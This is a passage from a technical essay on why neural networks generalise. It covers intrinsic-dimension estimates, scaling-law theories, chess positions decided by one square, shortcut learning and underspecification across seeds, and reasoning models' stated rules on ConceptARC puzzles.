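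Damian and colleagues prove that cases with an exponent above 2 are fragile. Applying a random linear transformation to the hidden coordinates before computing the answer makes the exponent at most 2 with probability 1. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) likewise treats models with a higher exponent as mostly carefully tuned examples. This is reassuring for tasks that come from nature, where the exact cancellations that parity needs are unlikely to occur. It is less reassuring for tasks that people design, because checksums and ciphers contain parities on purpose, and nobody has shown that the rules of a game behave like a random choice.

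The exponents also describe only how the amount of data needed grows with *d*. Damian and colleagues give a case with *r* hidden directions where the exponent is low but, they conjecture, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with *r*. With 30 hidden directions, that exponential factor could matter more than the exponent of *d*.

Their algorithm is special-purpose, so it doesn't show what an ordinary network can do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial of a few hidden directions from roughly *d* examples, close to the minimum for any method. Training the first layer works like repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix, which strengthens the dominant directions. Stopping too early leaves noise in the units, but continuing too long makes them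 all line up with the strongest direction and lose the others. The proof therefore uses a procedure that stops training the first layer at an intermediate point and then trains the second. The proof excludes some functions with a staircase structure, and whether the result extends to them is an open question.

Practitioners usually train all of a network's layers together, but the theory of this procedure is less advanced than that of training one layer at a time with a planned stop in between. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target made of two ReLUs, the most common type of unit, which replace negative values with zero. It notes that earlier analyses do not fully describe how standard gradient training learns even this target. For deeper networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a simplified model in which each layer selects the features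 that have a simple correlation with the answer. When the information exponent is at most 2, one such layer can find the hidden directions with about *d* examples.

Some results relax the other assumptions. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that tolerates labels corrupted by an adversary, again for Gaussian inputs. Bruna and Hsu mention work showing that the single-direction theory still holds under small departures from the Gaussian distribution. Photographs and chess positions depart from it much further, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another and no two pieces share a square. The theory is best read as showing that gradient descent can find some hidden structures from few examples but fails on others that are equally simple, and it does not predict how many chess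 positions a network needs.

### What familiar methods assume

Every common learning method relies on one of these assumptions, though its users often don't state it. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, relies on the manifold hypothesis and on smooth answers. On a surface of *m* dimensions, the distance to the nearest of *n* examples shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/*m*). With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.1 for *m* = 4, but 0.997 for *m* = 3,072. The method benefits from a low intrinsic dimension without needing to find the surface. But it gains almost nothing when the inputs fill the space, as the example with one relevant direction showed.

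Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with the few directions in which the data vary most. Fefferman and colleagues note that it works well for data near a flat subspace and poorly for data near a curved surface. A curve that winds through all 3,072 dimensions can need as many components. The method also does not use the labels. In photographs from a factory camera, changes in lighting may account for nearly all the variation and a hairline crack for almost none. Keeping only the main components would discard the crack the inspector is looking for.

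Sparse regression assumes that few variables matter. Its best-known form, the lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Sparse regression suits a medical study in which a few of 10,000 genes affect a disease, but not raw pixels, since moving the camera slightly changes which pixels show the object.

Kernel methods need the answer to lie in the components that the chosen similarity favours, but users can adjust the similarity to the data. Bruna and Hsu describe a procedure that fits a kernel method, finds the directions in which its predictions change most, stretches the similarity score along those directions and fits again. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the directions it found gave the most weight to pixels around the eyes and mouth. An earlier method of this kind replaced an exponential dependence on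 *d* with one on *r*, at least in how fast the error eventually shrinks. The first fit still has to be accurate enough to reveal the right directions.

Convolutional networks assume a compositional structure in which the small functions are local and the same everywhere in the picture. A filter in the first layer typically takes in 27 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 3 by 3 patch, and later layers combine the results from neighbouring patches. The network reuses the same filters across the picture.

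Much of a convolutional network's advantage depends on that assumption. If the pixels of every training and test picture were shuffled in the same way, the network would lose much of this advantage because its patches would contain unrelated pixels. The shuffle would not change the distances between pictures, the intrinsic dimension, or the number of relevant directions or variables, so nearest neighbours, principal components and the lasso would perform exactly as before. Low dimension in the general sense therefore cannot fully explain why convolutional networks beat the fully connected one on new CIFAR-10 pictures. Their design also uses the fact that nearby pixels in a picture are related.

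## Whether real data and tasks have low effective dimension

Measurements can support or weaken premise 3. Most estimate the dimension of the surface that the inputs, usually photographs, lie near. It is harder to measure whether the right answers depend on few coordinates, because the answers can be complicated even where the inputs are simple.

### Estimating a dimension from distances

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In *m* dimensions the factor is 2^*m*. So if data points are spread evenly over an *m*-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance *r* of any one of them grows in proportion to *r*^*m*, no matter how many coordinates each point has.

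Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into the estimator that most researchers use. For one data point, it takes the distances *T*₁, *T*₂, ..., *T*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours, from closest to furthest. If the closer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius *T*ₖ, each has probability *u*^*m* of lying within a share *u* of that radius. The average of ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) over the closer neighbours is then about 1/*m*, so the estimate is the inverse of that average:

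*m* ≈ [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σⱼ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) ]⁻¹

For example, if the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the two logarithms are 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.164, which gives a dimension of about 6. Distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 would give about 1. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. A single point gives a very noisy estimate, so researchers average the inverse estimates over many points and invert the result.

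Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the method to popular image datasets. The results depend on *k*, the number of neighbours.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

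### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture of a chosen class. If the class and 118 of the numbers stay fixed, the pictures can have at most ten dimensions, because the network's layers cannot add any. The estimates for these pictures settled at around ten.

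The method did worse when more numbers were free to vary. With 10,000 pictures and 32 free numbers, the estimates ranged from 16 to 28, depending on *k*. With 64 free numbers they ranged from 20 to 32, and with 128 the range was almost the same. The method needs small neighbourhoods, and a sample this size has none in 128 dimensions, because the factor *n*^(−1/*m*) by which the nearest distance shrinks is still 0.93 with 10,000 points. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet may well be too low for the same reason, even though ImageNet has over a hundred times as many pictures.

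Estimates of dimension vary with the method. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 from their own method with *k* = 5, and 7, 11 and 96 from three alternatives. They preferred their own because the alternatives failed to recover the ten dimensions of the artificial dog pictures. This is reasonable if real photographs resemble artificial ones in the ways that affect the estimates. Even 96 is only 3% of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the claim that photographs have far fewer dimensions than pixels is better supported than any particular estimate.

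A stronger objection applies when researchers use these estimators on the hidden layers of a network. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension if it stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most some fixed factor, as most kinds of layer do. Yet in common image and language networks, the estimates rise over the early layers. They must therefore be wrong about even the direction of change, so treating them as consistent underestimates does not help. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow how evenly the variance is spread over the directions of the space.

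### Dimension and the amount of data

If networks exploit low intrinsic dimension, they should need more examples when the dimension is higher. Pope and colleagues tested this with pictures of basenjis and beagles generated by BigGAN. They varied the number of free inputs to BigGAN from 16 to 128, kept the pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a ResNet-18 network to tell the two breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more pictures to reach a given test error.

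They then fixed the number of free inputs at 128 and varied the picture size from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, which made almost no difference. The result agrees with the theory, but the test was an easy one because they enlarged the pictures by copying pixels, which adds no new detail.

The evidence from real pictures is weaker. On pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the number of examples needed mostly increased with the estimated dimension, but some of the curves crossed when there were few examples. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 raised both the estimated dimension and the number of examples needed. But noise also hides the object in the picture, so the extra dimensions may not be the reason the task became harder.

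A better-controlled experiment used pictures of letters that the researchers could shift, scale, rotate and shear. As they increased the number of these changes from none to four, the dimension estimate for *k* = 5 rose from 3.2 to 9.4, and the network again needed more examples overall. Pope and colleagues conclude that how well a network generalises depends on several factors, including intrinsic dimension and how well separated the classes are.

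### Why 26 dimensions are still too many

Low intrinsic dimension does not explain the success of networks by itself, because the training pictures are far too few to cover the surface densely. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million pictures. Cutting each of 26 dimensions in half gives 2^26, or 67 million, cells, so at least 98% of them contain no training picture. With 43 dimensions there are 8.8 × 10^12 cells, or nearly seven million for each picture. Even two pictures in the same cell may not be similar, because each cell spans half the range of every dimension.

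Stone's rate leads to the same conclusion. If the target function has one derivative, halving the squared error takes 2^14, or about 16,000, times as much data in 26 dimensions, and about 6 million times as much in 43. These factors are far smaller than the one for all 150,528 pixel values, but multiplying ImageNet by 16,000 would still require 21 billion labelled pictures.

MNIST is a borderline case. Its 60,000 training digits are enough to fill a grid with nearly five divisions along each axis if the effective dimension is 7, but only about two if it is 13.

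The labels must therefore be much simpler than a typical smooth function on the surface. They may be constant over large regions, so that a network needs fine detail only near the boundaries between classes, or they may have the compositional structure that convolutional networks are designed for. Measuring the inputs alone cannot confirm either explanation.

### Testing for a surface

Fefferman and colleagues prove that a random sample can test the manifold hypothesis without any prior knowledge of how the data arise. The tester specifies a dimension *m*, a maximum volume *V*, a minimum reach *τ* and a tolerance *ε*. With high probability, the procedure then correctly reports one of two findings:

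- Some *m*-dimensional surface with volume at most *CV* and reach at least *τ*/*C* passes within a mean squared distance *Cε* of the data.
- No *m*-dimensional surface with volume at most *V*/*C* and reach at least *Cτ* passes within a mean squared distance *ε*/*C*.

Here *C* is a constant that depends only on *m*. At least one finding is always true, and in borderline cases both are, so either answer counts as correct. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of pixels.

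The proof does not give the value of *C*, and Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that nobody can run the test in practice without such constants. The theorem matters more for showing that independent random draws are enough to test whether data from a fixed source lie near a smooth surface, without assuming the answer first.

Even a positive result would concern only the mean squared distance between the inputs and the surface. If that mean were 0.01, one input in a hundred could still lie at a distance of 1, which is the radius of the ball that contains all the data. The result would also not cover the labels.

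The main limitation of using the result to defend generalisation is that the dimension estimate comes from the same data as the network's training. Suppose someone argues that a network trained on club games will be right about positions unlike any in those games, because chess positions lie near a low-dimensional surface and the network has learned how the evaluation varies along it. Their evidence for the surface is a dimension estimate from the same club games. If those games contain no positions with three queens a side, the estimate describes a surface without such positions. More club games would make the estimate more precise without covering those positions.

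For new positions from the same source, the reasoning is sound but roundabout. An ordinary test set requires the same assumption of independent draws, and it measures the network's errors directly instead of a condition that might help keep them low. Measuring the dimension may explain a good test score, but it adds little reason to believe it. For positions from other sources, the defender needs a reason that does not come from the sample.

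### Several surfaces, or none

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on several separate surfaces with different dimensions. A single smooth surface has the same dimension everywhere, which is implausible even for handwritten digits, since a 1 is little more than a stroke while an 8 has two loops that can vary separately.

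To test whether the classes lie on separate surfaces, they used networks that generate pictures from random numbers. Such a network is a continuous function, so it cannot turn one connected cloud of random numbers into two disconnected groups of pictures. It has to produce some pictures in between, such as shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8. They compared one network trained on all classes with a set of networks trained on one class each, using the same total computation. If the surfaces are separate, the set of networks should do better.

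Using a separate network for each class improved picture quality on three of the five datasets. On a standard score where lower is better, the result fell from 19.1 to 13.5 for MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 for CIFAR-10. Splitting these datasets at random instead of by class made the score worse, so the larger number of weights does not explain the gain. For SVHN, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, separate networks did much worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect that each had too few pictures to learn from. The estimated dimension also differed between classes in every dataset they examined except SVHN.

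This correction weakens premise 3 only slightly. A few separate surfaces are as easy to cover as one, and the surface with the highest dimension determines how much data is needed. But the correction does reveal more regions that the sample misses. The network also gives answers for inputs between the surfaces, and no training picture helps us tell whether those answers make sense.

Robinson and colleagues found a sharper departure in language models. These models divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the vectors lie on a smooth surface, a log-log plot of the number of tokens within a distance *r* of a given token against *r* is a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. The team looked for statistically significant bends in this line around each token of GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B.

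Statistical tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at between 33 and 68 tokens in each model. That is about one token in a thousand, but a smooth surface cannot have any such points, and the smallest p-values were below one in a million. The estimated dimensions varied widely. In Mistral7B, the estimate was 9 or less near a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more near another quarter.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a bend could also come from a surface that curves very tightly, since their test depends on an estimate of the reach. In either case, distance is a poor guide near those tokens, and they predict that prompts containing them will produce less stable answers. The irregularities seem to come at least partly from training rather than from language itself, because Llemma7B and Mistral7B have the same list of tokens but different patterns of rejections.

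### Predicting learning curves from dimension

If a network's success depends on intrinsic dimension, the dimension should predict how fast the error falls as the network grows. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived such a prediction. Researchers had found that the loss of a well-trained network falls in proportion to *N*^(−*α*), where *N* is the number of weights. If the network divides a *d*-dimensional surface into *N* cells and fits a flat piece to the function in each, the width of the cells is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). The error of a flat piece on a smooth function is proportional to the square of the cell width, so the squared-error loss is proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*). The predicted exponent is therefore *α* ≈ 4/*d*, or larger if the function is unusually simple.

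The prediction worked well in experiments where one network learned to imitate another, randomly chosen network with 2 to 19 inputs. Estimates of *d* from the imitator's last hidden layer closely matched 4/*α*. The theory also correctly predicted an exception, that *α* depended only on the larger part when the function to imitate was a sum of two parts that used different inputs.

The prediction also fitted CIFAR-10, but the trends on three other image datasets were less clear. For GPT language models, *α* was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. These results are consistent with the prediction as a lower limit on *α*, but the measured *α* is well above that limit. Within a single passage of text, they measured a dimension of only about 7, and concluded that one number may not describe the surface well.

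In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the number of training examples. They found good agreement for artificial tasks but called the relationship on standard image datasets "less clear". However, merging classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed it considerably, which suggests that the inputs matter.

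Later work on language gives mixed evidence. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, for models trained on web text, database code and short stories, the intrinsic dimension of token embeddings predicts how the loss falls with more data. But Robinson and colleagues tested four models and found that the dimension varies greatly from token to token, so it is unclear what a single figure measures.

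Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory could predict these exponents for a modern language model. Their own theory derives them from two statistics of the text, without using a surface. The first is the correlation between two tokens, which weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−*β*). With *P* training tokens, chance correlations are about *P*^(−1/2) in size, so a model can learn to use context only as far back as about *P*^(1/(2*β*)) tokens. The second is the uncertainty about the next token that a longer context could still remove, which falls as *n*^(−*γ*) when the context is *n* tokens long. Setting *n* to the longest context the model can learn to use gives an excess loss proportional to *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

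Cagnetta and colleagues measured *γ* as 0.325 for a collection of short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If *β* were 1, the first figure would mean that ten times as much text cuts the excess loss by about 31%. The predictions matched the learning curves of small models trained on both collections, including whole families of curves for different lengths of context, which is a harder test than matching one exponent per dataset. The theory assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. The team expects this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so only some learners can exploit the structure the theory relies on.

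Some researchers reverse the calculation and infer the dimension from the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) does this for published curves in several domains, using the formula *d* = 2/*α*, and takes the differences between domains as consistent with the manifold hypothesis. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers from a fitted exponent of 0.54 that its chemical data have a low dimension. For an exponent of 0.076, the formula 2/*α* gives a dimension of 26, while Sharma and Kaplan's gives 53. The curve cannot show which is right, or whether the data lie on a low-dimensional surface at all. Sharma and Kaplan warned that their theory would be tautological for real data without an independent measurement of the dimension. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) still calls their explanation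 "simple yet quite convincing", although the independent measurement fitted worst for language.

### Reasons from physics

One reason to expect low-dimensional structure comes from physics and does not depend on the training sample. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, Poldrack's source on locality and symmetry, argued in 2017 that a network has less to learn because of these two properties and because the equations of physics involve only low powers of their variables.

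A formula with one term for each pair of pixels in a million-pixel picture has about 5 × 10^11 coefficients. If only pixels that share an edge interact, about 2 million remain. If the interaction is also the same everywhere in the picture, there are two coefficients, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones, and a small sample can determine both.

Fefferman and colleagues also attribute low-dimensional structure to physical laws. They cite a study of many 3-by-3-pixel patches. Although each patch is described by nine numbers, the study found that the patches lie near a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle.

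This argument can support claims about photographs from places missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar city, because the same laws of optics apply there and the evidence for those laws comes from centuries of other experiments. The argument is weaker for labels. Physics explains why a picture changes smoothly as a cat turns its head, but people decided what counts as a cat. The argument also doesn't show whether a particular network has learned the structure that physics provides or some other pattern that fits the same pictures.

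### When one square decides the answer

Even simple chess endings can be as sensitive to a small change as the position with the queen on f3 or g3. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e3, Black has only a king on e7, and it is White's turn. White wins by moving the pawn to e4, which forces the black king to give way. If the pawn is already on e4, White has no waiting move, and the game is a draw with best play. The two positions differ in two of the 768 numbers in the plain encoding.

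A won chess position and a lost one can have the same 768 input numbers, because those numbers do not record whose turn it is. This happens when White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king attacks the enemy pawn and guards its own, so whoever has to move must leave their own pawn undefended and loses. Adding the side to move as an input distinguishes the two cases, but they then differ in only one of 769 numbers.

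Intrinsic dimension is of little use for chess. Strictly, it describes what happens as distances shrink to zero, but two different boards are always at least a fixed distance apart. Schulte and Rügamer make this point about language models, where a finite list of tokens has dimension zero by definition. The set of chess positions is also finite, so its dimension is zero however hard chess is. An estimator would still produce a number from distances between boards, but that number would describe how the boards are scattered, not whether neighbouring boards have similar values.

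Text is somewhat like this too, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. But a language model usually needs only a good probability for the next word, and many small clues contribute to that, whereas the result of a chess position can depend on a single fact.

The rules of chess share some of the simplicity of physical laws. They are short, and no move changes more than four squares. But the value of a position depends on what happens dozens of moves later, with each player choosing the best reply, so a one-square difference in the position can decide the result.

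Chess may still have low effective dimension in suitable coordinates. In the example with the pawn on e4, the result depends on whose turn it is when the kings face each other with one square between them. Chess players call this position of the kings the opposition, and its general form requires an odd number of squares between them. That number and the side to move are two coordinates that capture most of what a player needs to know about many such endings. Neither is among the 768 numbers, so a learner has to be given the side to move and work out the distance between the kings.

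## How learning the representation weakens the evidence from tests

According to premise 4, a network that learns its own features must infer from the sample which features matter. In many chess endings, for example, the distance between the kings matters.

### Leverage with fixed features

In linear regression with fixed features, a formula gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose a programmer describes a chess position *x* by a list of features φ(*x*), and the program's evaluation is a weighted sum of them. Let Φ be the table with one row for each training position and one column for each feature, and let *y* be the list of training labels. Least squares, which minimises the total squared error on the training positions, gives the weights (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ*y*. If each label contains independent noise with variance σ², the prediction at *x* has variance

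σ² φ(*x*)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(*x*)

Statisticians call the part after σ² the leverage of *x*. It is small for positions like those in the sample and grows with distance from them.

For example, suppose the only features are a constant 1 and White's lead in material, *z*. If 100 training positions have an average lead of zero and a standard deviation of two pawns, the leverage is 1/100 + *z*²/400. With label noise of 100 centipawns, the standard error of the prediction is 10 centipawns when material is level, 32 when White leads by six pawns and 100 when White leads by 20.

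The formula also shows when the training data cannot determine a weight. If no training position has a black king on a1, the column for that feature contains only zeros, so ΦᵀΦ has no inverse and the leverage is undefined. A neural network trained on the same positions would output an evaluation for a position with a black king on a1 without a comparable warning.

These standard errors are correct only if the model is correct. If extra material stops mattering beyond ten pawns, a straight line will be badly wrong at 20, by more than a standard error of 100 centipawns would suggest. The programmer may also have left out a feature that matters, but at least they chose the features for reasons that did not come from the sample.

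### When the network chooses the features

An engineer can apply the same formula to a neural network by using the outputs of its last hidden layer as φ(*x*). The formula treats those features as given, although the network learned them from the same data. It measures how far a new input lies from the sample in terms of those features, which may leave out information that matters.

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. Feature *a* is the animal's shape, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Feature *b* is the ground, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training set has 50 cows on grass and 50 camels on sand, so *a* and *b* agree in every picture. One network learns to use only the shape, and another only the ground.

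Suppose one network tells cows from camels by the animal's shape, another does so by the ground, and both fit the training set perfectly. If shape and ground also agree in 18,400 test pictures from the same source, both networks will classify every picture correctly. The rule of three then correctly puts each network's error rate on that source below 0.02%. But the networks disagree about every cow on sand and every camel on grass. In a new place where these make up 30% of the pictures, the shape network is always right and the ground network is right 70% of the time. A larger test from the original source would not help us choose between them. The two features are like Goodman's "green" and "grue", which fit the same evidence but lead to different predictions about later cases.

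A regression on both features would have shown that its prediction for a cow on sand was unreliable. Every entry of ΦᵀΦ is 100, so the matrix has no inverse and a cow on sand has no finite leverage. If one of the 100 pictures had shown a cow on sand, the off-diagonal entries would be 98. The leverage would then be 0.01 for a cow on grass and 1 for a cow on sand, so the prediction for a cow on sand would be as uncertain as a single label. In the ground network's one coordinate, however, every picture has a leverage of 0.01, so leverage doesn't distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on sand.

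### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They trained a small fully connected network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned to classify the objects by location instead of shape.

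At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by the object's shape, by its location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original layout can distinguish them. A test with random sizes would rule out counting pixels, but someone has to think of that possibility first. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have used location because of its design, so the architecture excludes a rule that the original data could not.

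They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The original test score was a fair measure of its performance at those hospitals but a poor guide to whether it could recognise pneumonia.

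Shortcuts can arise in two ways, which call for different checks. Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for classifying skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor's judgement may draw on facts that are not in the picture, in which case the most accurate network on such data has to use the ink. Every well-trained network would then share the fault, so retraining would not reveal it. In other cases, as with the cows, a rule without the shortcut scores just as well, and the training data do not determine which rule the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Retraining with a different random seed can reveal it, because the seed determines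 the starting weights and other arbitrary details of training, which can affect the rule the network learns.

### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, to ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the starting weights for the adaptation. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, distorted versions of the same pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

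| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Sampling error can't explain this, since it would be about 0.2 points with 50,000 pictures. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict which copies would be more accurate on distorted ones.

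However, all 50 copies lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated pictures, and the differences between seeds were small compared with that loss. On ObjectNet, average accuracy was nearly the same for every copy, but individual answers varied more. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, although part of that increase reflects the larger number of errors.

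Language models showed the effect more clearly. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each model's tendency to link "he" or "she" to an occupation followed the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A user could not have told from a model's accuracy how much it relied on this stereotype.

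Underspecification can also arise without learned features. In a standard model of epidemics, early infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days people stay infectious. Values of *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give a rate of 0.2 per day, and so do *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Early case counts therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs. Yet with the first pair about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, and with the second about 5%.

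D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants fall into clusters whose members nearly always occur together, so each predictor used a different variant from each cluster. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, and their ranking there was almost unrelated to their ranking on people from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

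Premise 4 therefore describes a difference of degree. A geneticist with a list of variants can see that two of them are near-duplicates and look for people in whom they differ. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that a deep network could have learned instead.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, also take shortcuts. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when given the grids as text, compared with 73.0% for people who saw them as pictures.

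The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave the rule of finding the values that occur least often and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but the grids encode colours as arbitrary numbers, so "second smallest" has no meaning for colours. In another puzzle, the rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes by size and then by colour number. It also fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

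*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 NeurIPS talk on this work, reports that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the puzzles they got right, and people for about 90%. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. Scores can also understate how often models find the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it solved only 5.6% without extra tools, although the models' rules for pictures often captured the intended idea.

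*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The best model would have got all ten right on about 63% of the puzzles if it had either found the general rule or failed completely on each one, and on about 1% if its errors had been independent. So on many puzzles it solved some grids but not others. Some of these failures may be slips in applying the right rule, because a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

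Differences between seeds persist too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of cases in which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied, so an ordinary test would have revealed some of the difference. The researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written, because the effects were no larger than the variation between seeds.

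### Do networks interpolate?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, dispute a common defence of test scores, which is that networks interpolate, meaning they fill in answers between training examples, and that new inputs usually lie between old ones. They count a new input as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

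In many dimensions, a new point rarely falls inside the convex hull of the sample unless the sample is very large. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the sample has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. For *d* = 100, that is about 10^13 points.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in learned representations. The last layer of a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet represents each picture by 512 numbers, of which they randomly selected 10, 20 or 30. The table shows the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures.

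| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding more numbers can only move pictures out of the hull, so practically none of the CIFAR or ImageNet pictures would be inside it with all 512 numbers. Networks still classify such pictures well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure.

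A low intrinsic dimension does not by itself make new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but every new point on it lies outside the polygon formed by the old points, however many there are. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, a new point is outside by at most five millionths of the radius. Measured by angle, it lies between two close neighbours, and most people would call this interpolation.

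Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this objection in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* and tests it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained a second network to compress the 128 outputs of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct the outputs from those numbers. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the hull.

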